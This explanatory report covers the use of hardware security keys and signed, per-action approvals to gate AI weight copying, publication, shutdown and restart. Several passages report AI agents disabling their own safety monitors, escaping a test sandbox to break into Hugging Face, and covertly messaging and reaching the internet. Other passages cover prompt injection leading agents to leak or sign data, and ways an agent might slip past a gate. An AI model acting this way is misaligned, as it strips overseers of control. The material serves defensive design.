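# Physical cryptographic keys as a control on AI shutdown and model weight release

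## What a key gate is and which AI actions it could guard

A security key is a small physical device that stores a secret number and uses it to sign messages without revealing it. Companies mainly give them to staff for safe logins. Some AI developers now also use them to control a few actions with large consequences, and security researchers have proposed further uses. The actions mainly concern either a model's *weights* (the trained numbers that make up the model and let anyone with a copy run it) or the shutdown and restart of running systems. The aim is for such an action to go ahead only after particular people have approved it, in a way that a machine can check.

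An engineer at an AI company might need to copy a model's weights to a new server. The company requires two people to approve every copy, so the storage system rejects the engineer's command. The engineer plugs in a security key and signs the request. A colleague reads the request, asks what the new server is for, and signs with a second key. The storage system checks both signatures and begins copying.

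Each of the two devices uses a linked pair of numbers. The device makes signatures with the *private key*, which stays inside it. The *public key* is for checking those signatures, and the company can store it openly because nobody can feasibly work back from it to the private key. A *signature* is a value computed from the private key and one particular message, so a signature on one request fails the check if someone attaches it to another. The engineer and the colleague are *key-holders*, meaning their signatures count towards an approval. The *enforcement point* is the software or hardware that checks the signatures and allows or refuses the copy. "Gate" here means the whole arrangement of devices, people, rules and enforcement point. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its security catalogue, calls the rule that two authorised people must approve *dual authorization*,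 or two-person control. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, extends that catalogue to model weights.

A password could also prove that someone approved, but anyone who copies the password can use it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for giving AI programs safer credentials, describes a 2025 case in which malicious versions of a software package called Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The credentials were in files that any program on those machines could read. A private key in dedicated hardware isn't stored in such a file. In the design in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), the hardware generates the private key internally and gives the attached computer only the result of each computation.

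### Who is asking, and whether the action may happen

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request. The engineer's signature matches the engineer's public key, so the request came from someone with the engineer's device. *Authorization* determines whether that person may take a particular action. An engineer with a valid signature may still not be allowed to copy weights. The colleague's signature serves both purposes because it identifies the colleague and records their consent to the copy.

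Systems often handle authentication well and authorisation badly. Ganesan recounts a 2025 incident on GitHub, the code-hosting service, in which an AI coding agent worked with a genuine access token, a string of characters that software uses as a password. The token gave the agent access to every repository its user could reach. An outsider planted instructions in a public bug report, and the agent followed them, reading private repositories and publishing what it found. Authentication worked throughout, but the user had authorised far more access than the task needed.

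Organisations usually authorize people according to their jobs. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation, recommends role-based and privilege-based limits on who may access model weights. But a role is a standing permission, so someone whose role allows copying the weights can do so repeatedly without new approval. A key gate can add a permission that covers only one occasion. In Ganesan's design, a service that receives a request first checks that the credential is valid and the signature is genuine and fresh. It then checks that the action is within limits a named person signed in advance. For actions on a high-risk list, it also requires a new human signature for that specific action.

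### The limit set by the enforcement point

A gate controls only the actions that must pass through its enforcement point. If a nightly backup job copies the same weight files to a second building, or an administrator can read the server's disks directly, the weights can leave without any signature, even though the engineer's command still requires two.

Real systems have such gaps. Ganesan's authenticator has to sign for every action that needs a credential, but an agent can edit a local file without one, so the authenticator doesn't check that edit. Monitoring software also depends on coverage, and OpenAI has seen several cases of its agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of its security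 measures for more capable models, lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do.

The enforcement point for weights also needs to sit on a machine that the person or program making the request cannot alter. Ganesan identifies a recurring fault in attacks on coding agents: the safeguards ran inside the program they were supposed to restrain, so text that subverted the program could subvert the safeguards too. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area holding the weights, regardless of approvals, so that a thief who gets past every other control still cannot extract a large model in a useful time. Anyone judging a gate will probably learn more from a complete list of routes to the weights than from the mathematics of the signatures.

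### Six actions and the cost of a mistake

How strict a gate should be depends on whether the company can undo an action it approved by mistake, and on what it loses by refusing one that should have gone ahead.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | It can end the access, but cannot recall copies made in the meantime | Research or service work waits |
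| Moving weights | Yes, while every copy stays on machines it controls | A late migration or training run |
| Publishing weights | No | A later release |
| Stopping a system | Usually, if the weights and saved work survive | Harm continues |
| Restarting a system | It can stop the system again, but not reverse harm done meanwhile | Users and dependent services go without |
| Changing the gate's own rules | It can restore the old rule, but not reverse what passed under the new one | A lost key or a faulty rule may lock everyone out |

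Reading model weights is hard to guard with a key gate because machines do it constantly. Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to produce answers) and research on a model's internal workings as tasks that need direct access to weights. No group of people could sign for each read. The draft instead allows only tested and cryptographically signed code to run next to the weights. It lets each organisation choose which actions need dual authorization, with emphasis on operations involving the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. In practice, people guarding reads would mostly be approving access for a new person or program.

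Moving weights within the company is reversible in principle, since staff can delete the extra copy. Once a copy leaves the company, staff can no longer ensure that it is deleted. Anthropic worries that a thief could run a stolen model on other infrastructure, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. Publishing the weights gives outsiders the same ability, and Anthropic expects that they could easily bypass or remove the model's safeguards through further training. By contrast, a company that wrongly refuses to publish can still publish later. The delay may lose it customers or deprive researchers of a useful model, but it rules out few future options. Of the six actions, publication seems to be the one where requiring several signatures imposes the least burden relative to what it protects.

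For stopping a system, the risk of delay weighs against requiring several signatures. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolation of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a new rule that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff could not follow that rule if a key gate took an hour to gather the signatures needed for a pause.

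OpenAI reported in August that its security work, which included a pause in some training, had brought significant cost and delay, and that its largest planned run of one kind of training remained on hold. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could also do harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on shutting down powerful AI systems, would have regulators consider the risk to critical infrastructure. It would also require companies to preserve the weights after an ordered shutdown, which would keep a restart possible.

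A restart usually allows more time for thought, and the same incident suggests why that time is worth taking. Early in July, OpenAI's security team found that agents had disrupted an internal software service. The team repaired the service and let security tests resume, but the leaders handling the response did not yet know that agents had been using it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Within days of the restart, agents had broken into Hugging Face. Requiring two signatures for the restart would not have told the leaders what the agents had been doing, but having to justify the restart to a second person might have prompted someone to investigate.

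Changes to the gate's own rules belong on the list because those rules control how every other action is guarded. Someone who can change "two signatures" to "one" doesn't need a second key. AI programs could weaken controls too. OpenAI's agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. It also requires a cryptographic signature on each change so that a reviewer can trace it to its author. But rules that are too rigid may leave a company unable to repair its own gate, for example if changing the list of key-holders requires a signature from someone who has just lost a key.

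### Outsiders, insiders and AI agents

An *outsider* starts with no legitimate access, and outsiders vary widely in ability. Anthropic's standard is meant to stop activist hackers, criminal groups and corporate spies, among others, but not states that target the company specifically. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. A gate helps against weaker outsiders because one stolen account is no longer enough. The strongest operations have the resources to look for a way around the gate or to recruit someone inside.

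An *insider* is an employee or contractor who already has some access and may hold a security key. Anthropic separates "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" ones, who have lasting access or can request it for a limited time. Its 2025 standard covers only basic insiders, so it excludes a dishonest engineer who is entitled to request access, even though requiring a second person's approval would be an obstacle to that engineer.

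The third adversary is an *AI agent*, a program built on an AI model that takes actions in company systems with little or no supervision. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat, but leave measures specific to them for later drafts. In one precedent, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July 2026. Physical keys are attractive against this adversary because, as Ganesan notes, the standard login credentials built on such devices require a human gesture at every use, which an autonomous program cannot supply. An agent may still find a route that no key guards, or write a request that a hurried person signs. It may also be acting for someone else, as in the GitHub case, where an outsider steered an ordinary agent with text it was bound to read.

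### Uses in service and uses on paper

Controls on access to model weights are already in use. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that employees who need access must use a physical security key and get a second person's authorization. OpenAI had earlier adopted multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, though such approval need not involve a physical device. Thiergart and colleagues' stricter regime is a preliminary draft, and Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the authenticator.

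Signed approval for shutdown and restart is less advanced. OpenAI has announced clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but its announcement describes responsibilities and alerts, not signatures. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require companies to be able to shut their systems down but does not prescribe keys for doing so. Other proposals would build enforcement into the chips, which would stop working unless they received a fresh signed licence.

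## How a security key proves it holds a secret without revealing it

The enforcement point that checks an approval usually runs on a different machine from the key-holder's, and an attacker may be reading or altering the traffic between the two. Methods of proving identity differ in how much they reveal to such an attacker.

An engineer who logs in with a password has to send the whole password to the server, so anyone who intercepts it, or tricks the engineer into typing it into a fake page, can log in as the engineer until the password changes. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the agency's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), sets a minimum of 15 characters for passwords used without a second factor. Length makes a password harder to guess but doesn't protect it from eavesdropping.

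A one-time code reveals much less. An app on the engineer's phone shares a secret number with the server. Both combine the secret with the current time or a counter to produce a short code, sometimes only six digits long. NIST requires time-based codes to change at least every two minutes and servers to accept each code only once, so an eavesdropper can't reuse a code that the server has already accepted. But a fake website can collect a code from the engineer and pass it to the real server before it expires, because the code doesn't depend on which site the engineer is using. The server also has to store the secret, and anyone who copies it can produce the engineer's codes from then on.

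The server sends the security key a fresh random value, the *challenge*, and the key returns a signature on it. An eavesdropper on this *challenge-response* exchange can't reuse the signature, because the server sends a different challenge each time. Copying the server's records doesn't help an attacker either, because they contain only the public key. But an intruder who can alter those records could replace the engineer's public key with a different one, so NIST requires servers to protect public keys against modification.

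### Replayed and reflected answers

If the server always sent the same challenge, a signature would be no safer than a password. An eavesdropper could record it once and send it again, which is a *replay attack*. To prevent this, the server makes each challenge a *nonce*, a value it uses only once. NIST requires the nonce to be at least 64 bits long. A server that sent a million random challenges of that length would have about a 1 in 37 million chance of repeating one.

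A nonce does not stop an attacker who captures a fresh answer, blocks it and delivers it later. Some car keys have this weakness. Servers can limit the risk by making each challenge expire quickly.

In a *reflection attack*, an attacker answers a machine's challenge by getting the same machine to compute the answer. Suppose servers A and B use one shared secret to prove their identities to each other. An attacker poses as B, and A sends a challenge. The attacker opens another connection to A and sends the same challenge back. A computes the answer, and the attacker returns it on the original connection. A accepts it because B would have computed the same answer. If each answer must also include the name of the server that computed it, A will reject the reflected answer because it contains A's name instead of B's. Giving each server its own key pair also prevents the attack, since a signature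 made with A's private key fails the check against B's public key.

The key's signed response should also identify the site it is meant for. Otherwise, a fake website can request a challenge from the real server, pass it to the engineer, and send back a signature that is fresh and genuine. The server can detect this relay only if the signature covers the address of the site that requested the signature.

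### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

The mathematician Claus Schnorr devised a protocol simple enough to work through by hand. All its arithmetic uses remainders. "Modulo 23" means dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder, so 32 becomes 9.

The numbers p = 23 and g = 2 are public. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, so exponents can be reduced modulo q = 11. The device's private key is x = 7. Its public key is y = 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

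Computing y from x is quick. Finding x from y is called the *discrete logarithm problem*. With numbers this small, anyone can solve it by listing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13) and finding 13 in seventh place. For large numbers, nobody knows a practical way to solve it on ordinary computers. NIST's minimum strength for authentication keys is 112 bits, which corresponds to roughly 5 × 10³³ steps for an attacker.

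To prove that it holds x, the device exchanges three messages with the server:

1. The device picks a secret random number, r = 5, and sends the *commitment* t = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The server sends a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The device sends the answer s = r + c·x = 5 + 3·7 = 26, which leaves 4 modulo 11.

The server then checks whether gˢ equals t·yᶜ modulo 23. The left side is 2⁴ = 16. On the right side, 13³ = 2197, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23, and 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves 16. The two sides match because t = gʳ and y = gˣ, so t·yᶜ is g to the power r + c·x, the same sum the device used to compute s.

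This convinces the server because the device had to send t before it saw c. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same t could calculate x from the two answers, by the subtraction shown below. So someone who doesn't know x can prepare for at most one challenge, and there is a 1 in 11 chance that the server will pick it. With the much larger numbers used in practice, the chance is negligible.

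The eavesdropper sees t = 9, c = 3 and s = 4. The answer s alone fits every possible private key, because r masks the key. For example, s would also be 4 if x were 1 and r were 1, or if x were 2 and r were 9. To rule those out, the eavesdropper would have to compute r from t or x from y, and both are discrete logarithm problems.

There is also a more general argument that the exchange reveals nothing new. Anyone can invent a record that passes the check, without using x, by working backwards. Suppose they first choose c = 2 and s = 6. Then 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 18 and 13² leaves 8, so t multiplied by 8 must also leave 18, and t = 8 works. If the server picks its challenges at random, invented records look exactly like genuine ones and occur with the same frequencies, so an eavesdropper can learn nothing from a genuine record that they could not have produced alone.

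A gate's stored record of this exchange would prove nothing to an auditor, who could not tell whether the server had invented it. The usual remedy is to replace the server's challenge with a *hash* of the commitment and the message, which is a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if either one changes. The device therefore cannot choose the challenge first and work backwards, and the result is a signature that anyone can check later. *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017) specifies a one-message proof of this kind. EdDSA, a signature method that many security keys support, has the same structure.

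The protection fails completely if the device ever uses the same r twice. Suppose it answers a second challenge, c = 5, with r = 5 again. The new answer is 5 + 5·7 = 40, which leaves 7. An eavesdropper notices that t was 9 both times and subtracts one answer from the other:

x = (7 − 4) / (5 − 3) = 3/2 = 7 modulo 11

Dividing 3 by 2 here means finding the number that gives 3 when doubled. That number is 7, because 2 × 7 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. The two answers have therefore revealed that the private key is 7. ECDSA, another common signature method, uses a different formula but fails in the same way. EdDSA reduces the risk by calculating r from the message and a secret, so a poor source of random numbers can't cause a repeat.

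### From registration to a checked signature

Modern security keys generally follow FIDO2, which combines a web standard with a protocol for communicating with the key. The web standard, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, lets sites request signatures from the key. The protocol comes from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. In a gate, the page where key-holders approve requests would act as the website.

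The engineer first has to *register* the key. The website sends a challenge, its domain name and the engineer's account details. When the engineer touches the key, it generates a new key pair for that website and returns the public key, which the server stores with the engineer's account. Other websites get unrelated key pairs, so they cannot compare public keys to identify a shared visitor. Some security keys save memory by encrypting the private key and storing the encrypted copy with the website, but only the same device can decrypt it.

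Every later check depends on the server linking the right device to the right person at this point, which cryptography can't guarantee. In one of W3C's examples, an employer mails each worker a preconfigured key and sends a temporary PIN by another route, so a thief would have to intercept both.

When the engineer later uses the key, the server sends a new challenge. In W3C's sample code, the challenge is 32 random bytes, four times NIST's minimum. The browser puts the challenge and the requesting site's address in a record, then gives the key the site's domain name and a hash of the record.

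The security key then looks for a private key it created for that domain. If the engineer has followed a link to a lookalike site, the browser passes on the lookalike's domain and the security key finds no matching private key to sign with. Even if it did return a signature, the signature would cover the wrong address, and the real server would reject it. NIST classes WebAuthn as *phishing-resistant* because this protection works without the engineer having to notice anything. The protection still depends on the browser, since the security key has no other way to identify the site.

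Website operators can make the binding wider or narrower. A key pair for example.com also works on login.example.com, and the 2026 version of the standard lets a site publish a list of related domains that may share its key pairs. Each additional address is another place a signature request can come from. However, the browser's record contains the exact address, so a server that guards something valuable can accept only one address.

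Next, someone must touch the key or take a similar action, which W3C requires at every authentication. NIST calls the purpose of this step *authentication intent*. Malware on the engineer's laptop can request signatures, but it can't press the button. A touch doesn't distinguish the engineer from a thief, so the server can also require a PIN or fingerprint, which the key checks without sending it anywhere. NIST requires PINs to have at least four characters and keys to stop working after at most ten wrong attempts in a row. A thief would guess a random four-digit PIN within those ten attempts about once in 1,000 thefts, and a random six-digit PIN about once in 100,000. NIST allows fingerprint readers to mistake a stranger for the owner at most once in 10,000 comparisons, but it also requires an alternative for people who can't or won't use biometrics, so a thief may be able to try the PIN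 instead.

The server has to require the PIN or fingerprint check explicitly, because WebAuthn's default setting for it is "preferred". Under that setting, the server accepts an answer from a key that checked only for a touch.

The key now signs the browser's hash together with its own record, which is normally 37 bytes long. Thirty-two of those bytes are a hash of the domain name. One byte contains yes-or-no flags, including whether somebody touched the key and whether the key checked a PIN or fingerprint. The other four are a counter that goes up with each signature.

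When the server receives the answer, it checks that the challenge matches the one it sent and that the address matches its own. It reads the flags and checks the signature against the public key on file. It also checks the counter, because a number that has not risen since the last visit may mean that somebody has copied the private key to another device. This is weak evidence, because a malfunction or two answers arriving in the wrong order can produce the same result, and some keys leave the counter at zero.

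### Evidence about the device

The server receives these flags but has no direct access to the device that sets them. W3C's standard allows an "authenticator" to be software on an ordinary computer, and it defines a simulated one for automated tests, in which the tester chooses whether the user counts as verified. An AI agent that managed to register such a program as a key-holder's device could report a touch with every signature. Ganesan's observation that an autonomous program can't supply the human gesture therefore holds only if the server can verify that the authenticator is real hardware.

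A server can identify the model of a security key through *attestation*. During registration, the device signs the new public key with another private key, which its manufacturer installed, and sends the manufacturer's certificate with it. The server checks the certificate against a list of accepted manufacturers and models. In W3C's "basic" form of attestation, devices of the same model often share one attestation key, so that websites can't use it to tell devices apart and track individuals.

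W3C also defines an enterprise form of the statement that can include a serial number. A company could use that number to confirm that the engineer registered the key it had issued and not another of the same model. Some devices instead sign the statement with the key pair they have just created, or send no statement. The server then has no evidence of where the key pair came from.

Each website's operator decides whether to require attestation. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* recommends it for federal agencies' staff and contractors. For public services, NIST advises against turning people away for lack of it, because few consumer products offer it and people might use weaker methods instead, such as codes sent by text message. A company that buys the security keys for its own key-holders doesn't have this problem.

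### Device-bound and synced passkeys

A *passkey* is a WebAuthn credential that lets a person sign in without first typing a username. A *device-bound* passkey can't leave the device that created it, while a *synced* passkey has its private key copied by a cloud service to the person's other phones and computers. One flag in the key's signed record shows whether the passkey can be copied, and it never changes after registration. Another shows whether a backup currently exists. A server can therefore refuse synced passkeys, but it again needs attestation to be sure that the flags are accurate.

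Syncing lets someone who loses a phone keep access to their accounts, but it also creates more ways to obtain the private key. NIST lists break-ins at the cloud service and abuse of its account-recovery process among the threats. Some services also let people share passkeys, and NIST notes that some of them encourage this as a safer alternative to sharing passwords. In a gate, sharing would defeat the requirement for two people, because a colleague who had the engineer's synced passkey could supply both of the signatures needed to copy the weights. Employers can prevent much of this with software that manages their staff's devices.

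NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets out three levels of confidence that the person logging in controls the registered device.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Basic | High | Very high |
| Proofs needed | One, such as a password | Two of different kinds | Two, one of them a cryptographic key |
| Protection against fake websites | Not required | Recommended, and the server must offer it | Required |
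| Protection against replay | Not required | Required | Required |
| A deliberate act at each login | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Private key that can be copied | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Longest session before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours |

Synced passkeys can reach Level 2 at most. A device-bound security key with a PIN can reach Level 3, but so can some other authenticators, such as a security chip inside a laptop. NIST used to require a hardware-based authenticator at Level 3, but according to its *Change Log* it now requires a private key that can't be exported. A laptop's chip qualifies if the main processor can't extract the key. Staff can unplug a separate security key and lock it away, but a built-in chip is available whenever the laptop is on. Anyone assessing a gate should therefore ask which devices it accepts,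 even if it meets Level 3.

The levels also apply to logins rather than individual actions. After a Level 3 login, the server can rely on a temporary session credential for up to 12 hours, as long as the engineer stays active. An intruder who takes over the session can issue commands without touching the security key. To prevent that, the gate must require a new signature for each specific action.

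### The person behind the signature

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular private key to answer a particular challenge. The attestation and the flags, if the server has checked them, also show that the private key is in a certain model of device, and that somebody touched the device and passed its PIN or fingerprint check. None of this shows who that person was. W3C points out that several people may know the same PIN or enrol their fingerprints on one device, and the server would treat them all as the same user. NIST accepts that anyone determined to share an authenticator can do so. If an engineer going on holiday left the key and its PIN with a colleague, the gate's log would record the colleague's approvals as the engineer's.

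The server also can't detect coercion, because a touch and a correct PIN set the same flags whether the key-holder acts freely or under threat.

It is harder still to establish what the key-holder believed they were approving. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the device can register only the gesture. The hash it receives does not show whether the engineer is logging in or releasing a model. If the key has no screen, the key-holder must rely on the computer to describe the request, and malware on that computer could describe one request while submitting another. W3C also warns of web pages that place a false display over a real one so that people click on something they did not intend.

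Some people approve requests without reading them. NIST no longer accepts a login method in which people compared two codes and then tapped to approve, partly because attackers sent people one request after another. Someone who receives enough requests may approve one just to make them stop.

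## Tying the signature to one specific action

A security key protects the login but not the commands that follow it. While the session stays open, malware on the engineer's laptop could copy the weights to server C, even after the engineer unplugs the key.

Online banks faced this problem long before AI companies did. *Optimised to Fail* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009), a study of card readers for British online banking, describes malware that starts a fraudulent payment while the customer is trying to make a real one, then uses the customer's valid one-time code to authorise the fraudulent payment. UK losses from online banking fraud reached £21.4 million in the first half of 2008, up 185% on a year earlier. The remedy was *transaction authentication*, in which the device computes the code from the payment details, so a code for one payment doesn't work for another.

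A gate can do the same by requiring a signature on each action. Better session security can't fully replace these signatures. Ganesan binds each temporary access token to a key in hardware, so a thief can't use a stolen token on another machine, but this doesn't establish which commands the person at the original machine wanted.

### What the signed request has to contain

To get a signature on an action, the gate writes the request as a short structured text, including a nonce from the enforcement point, and hashes it. The security key signs this hash in place of the random challenge it would sign at login. Ganesan's design obtains human approvals this way, so people can use ordinary security keys and phones. The enforcement point then uses the same format to write out the command it is about to carry out, and hashes that too. If someone has changed "server B" to "server C", the hashes differ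 and the copying doesn't start.

The request needs at least five fields:

| Field | Example for a copy of the weights | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Copy | Someone uses an approval for copying to publish the model |
| Target | Hash of the weight files, address of the new server | The approval also fits another model or another destination |
| Requester | The engineer's account | Another person or an AI agent uses the engineer's approval |
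| Expiry | 14:30 today | Someone keeps the approval and uses it after circumstances have changed |
| Nonce | 32 random bytes | The same approval works twice before it expires |

British banks left out or shortened several of these fields, and Drimer and colleagues worked out the consequences. The customer put a bank card into a handheld reader and typed a PIN and some numbers. The card computed a code from those numbers using a secret it shared with the bank. Depending on the mode, the numbers were either a challenge from the bank's website or an account number and an amount.

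The reader used the same field to send the card either a challenge or an account number, without marking which it was, so a code for a £0 payment was also a valid answer to a challenge. A fraudster could have asked a customer to make a harmless-looking test payment and used the code for something else. The risk was low at the time because the only bank whose reader accepted £0 payments didn't use the challenge mode, but the researchers couldn't tell whether that was deliberate. German readers avoided the problem by including the type of request in the calculation.

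NatWest's codes covered only the last four digits of the destination account, so about one account in 10,000 would match by chance. They didn't cover the amount. A gate would have a similar flaw if key-holders signed "copy weights to the research cluster" without specifying which weights.

The codes from Barclays show why a request needs an expiry time even if nobody can use it twice. Each code depended on a counter in the card, so the bank would reject a repeat. But the bank contributed nothing to the calculation and couldn't tell when the card had produced the code. A rigged shop terminal could have collected codes during an ordinary purchase, and they would have worked later if the customer hadn't logged in to the bank in the meantime.

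NatWest did supply a random number, but it had only four digits. Suppose a thief has collected answers to 100 random challenges and then sees 100 new ones from the bank. That makes 10,000 pairs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. The chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

With 32 random bytes, the chance would be negligible. Drimer and colleagues trace several of the flaws to the banks' wish to reduce how much customers had to type. A gate's designers have little reason to shorten the fields of a request, because software fills them in.

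The requester field has become more important now that AI agents work in people's accounts. Ganesan lists missing attribution among the recurring faults in recent incidents. An agent often uses its user's credential, so the service can't tell which of them made a request. In Ganesan's design, each signed request identifies the agent's own credential and the *mandate* the agent is acting under, which is a list of permissions that a named person has signed. One flag shows that the action falls within the mandate, and another shows that a person approved this particular action.

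### What the key-holder sees

A complete request protects the weights only if the key-holder reads the same request that the computer submits. Most security keys have no screen, so an attacker who controls the computer can display a request naming server B while the key signs the hash of one naming server C, and the signature still passes every check.

Adding a second key-holder may not help. If both people read the description on the same compromised approval page, they will both sign the wrong request in good faith, and the weights will still go to server C. The two signatures prove only that two authorised people used their keys.

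One response is to show the request on a separate device. Ganesan's authenticator, a program that holds the agent's keys outside the agent's control, sends a summary of the action to the approver's phone, so malware that controls only the agent can't choose what the approver reads. For full protection, the phone would have to compute the hash from the text on its screen. If it received the text and the hash separately, whoever controlled the sender could send a hash that didn't match the text. This matters because the authenticator may run on a developer's laptop, and Ganesan's analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights there.

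### Card readers with screens

Drimer and colleagues considered a signing device with its own trustworthy display the robust solution, but such devices typically cost $100 or more in 2009. The banks gave customers cheaper readers that had a small screen but received no information from the bank. Customers had to type the payment details themselves, and the prompt for the destination account on Barclays' reader was "REF:". A customer who took the account number from a fake web page would have authorised a payment to a thief, even though the reader correctly displayed the thief's account number.

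*Designed to Fail* (Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2012) found the same weakness in readers that accept eight-digit challenges. A customer can't tell whether a number that looks random is really an amount or the last eight digits of a thief's account. Longer challenges would let the reader show more, but customers will type only so many digits.

Connecting the reader to the computer removes the typing. Blom and colleagues studied the e.dentifier2, a Dutch bank's USB-connected reader with a screen that could show 68 characters. They set two conditions for such a device. The text on the screen must always be part of what the card signs, and the card must sign only after the user has consented.

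The reader did not meet the second condition. When the customer pressed OK, the reader notified the computer, which then sent the command to sign. An infected computer could send that command without waiting for the customer to press OK. The customer had already entered a PIN at the start of the transaction, and the payment details disappeared from the screen in less than a second. Blom and colleagues demonstrated the attack in a real banking session.

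The researchers suspect that the flaw came from a feature for long messages. If a payment needed more than 68 characters, pressing OK could mean either "show the next part" or "sign", and the computer, not the reader, controlled which one it meant. The manufacturer's patent application described a similar device without this flaw. They argue that testing every type of message at every stage of the exchange would have exposed the flaw.

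The screen also didn't show the destination account. For a payment, it showed only the number of transfers and the total amount, so a transfer of the right amount to the wrong account would have looked normal even on a reader that waited for the OK button. Two Swedish banks had readers with screens but didn't use the screens to show any payment details.

The Dutch bank had the reader redesigned. Radboud University's *ABN AMRO e.dentifier2* describes later tests in which a Lego robot pressed the buttons while software worked out how the device behaved. The tests found the flaw in the old reader and confirmed that the updated one didn't have it. ABN AMRO now asks customers without business accounts to use the reader without its cable. A German bank avoided a two-way connection from the start by using a reader that picked up the payment details from a flickering barcode on the computer screen,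 so the computer couldn't send it a signature request.

A screen would help key-holders in a similar way, within limits. They could recognise the names of a model and a server, and both might fit into 68 characters. The usual kind of hash takes 64 characters, but nobody could tell by looking at it whether it belonged to the right weight files. Key-holders would still depend on someone else to ensure the name on the screen matched the hash in the request. They would also need to know, from a source other than the request, where the weights were supposed to go.

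### When an AI agent asks for the signature

Developers now let AI agents sign software changes and documents. Keeping the private keys in hardware prevents an agent from leaking them. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Leo Sambrook and Sampo Sovio of Huawei examined whether this protection also prevents an agent from misusing them.

Once an agent has a valid signing session, the hardware signs whatever arrives through it. The hardware cannot distinguish a request that reflects the operator's intent from one that an outsider planted in a document or email the agent read (*prompt injection*). Security researchers call a program that others can trick into misusing its authority a *confused deputy*. A key-holder's device would have the same weakness if it accepted requests without a fresh touch.

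Sambrook and Sovio tested this problem on three AI models that tend to follow planted instructions. With the private key behind a hardware-style interface and all the researchers' other protections switched off, the agent signed a file chosen by the attacker in 18 of 108 trials (17%). In another 36 trials, the key was in an ordinary file, and the agent disclosed it eight times. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 trials (18.1%).

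None of the 144 attacks succeeded against the full design, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. The researchers used a software imitation of the hardware for these attacks, but separately confirmed that their system worked with a real security chip. Signing with that chip took about 0.35 seconds without the slower AI-based check described below.

### Specifying the action in advance

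Most of the improvement came from a simple comparison of two hashes. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator computes the hash of the document to be signed and registers it through an interface the agent can't use. When the agent later asks for a signature, the software hashes the submitted document and refuses if the two hashes differ. The comparison takes less than a millisecond and doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement. Any substitute document has a different hash, so the zero in the results follows almost directly from the design and would hold for models that are much easier to fool.

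However, the operator must have the final document at the start. Sambrook and Sovio give the example of a software fix. An operator who has already reviewed the fix can register its hash and let the agent apply it, but one who asks the agent to find and fix a bug has nothing to register, because the fix doesn't exist yet.

Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, extend the idea to a series of steps. In their design, a member of staff writes out each step of a task, with the software tool the agent may use and the values it may enter. The staff member's software then links the steps by hashes, starting from the end:

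1. It hashes the last step and adds the result to the step before it.
2. It hashes that combined step, adds the result to the one before, and continues back to the beginning.
3. The staff member signs the hash of the first step together with the number of steps.

Each step contains the hash of the next, so one signature covers the whole plan. Changing, removing or reordering any step causes a mismatch. The system releases one step at a time and carries out the agent's command only if it fits that step. If the signed step says to send a quarterly report to stakeholders A and B, a planted instruction to send it to someone else has no effect.

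Weng and colleagues also tested weaker versions. When the system checked only the opening signature, it carried out plans with swapped, altered and added steps. Checking the chain of hashes detected the changes but didn't stop the agent from acting. For that, the system also had to compare each command with the signed step before carrying it out. A gate could fail in the same way if it verified signatures correctly but didn't make the action depend on the result.

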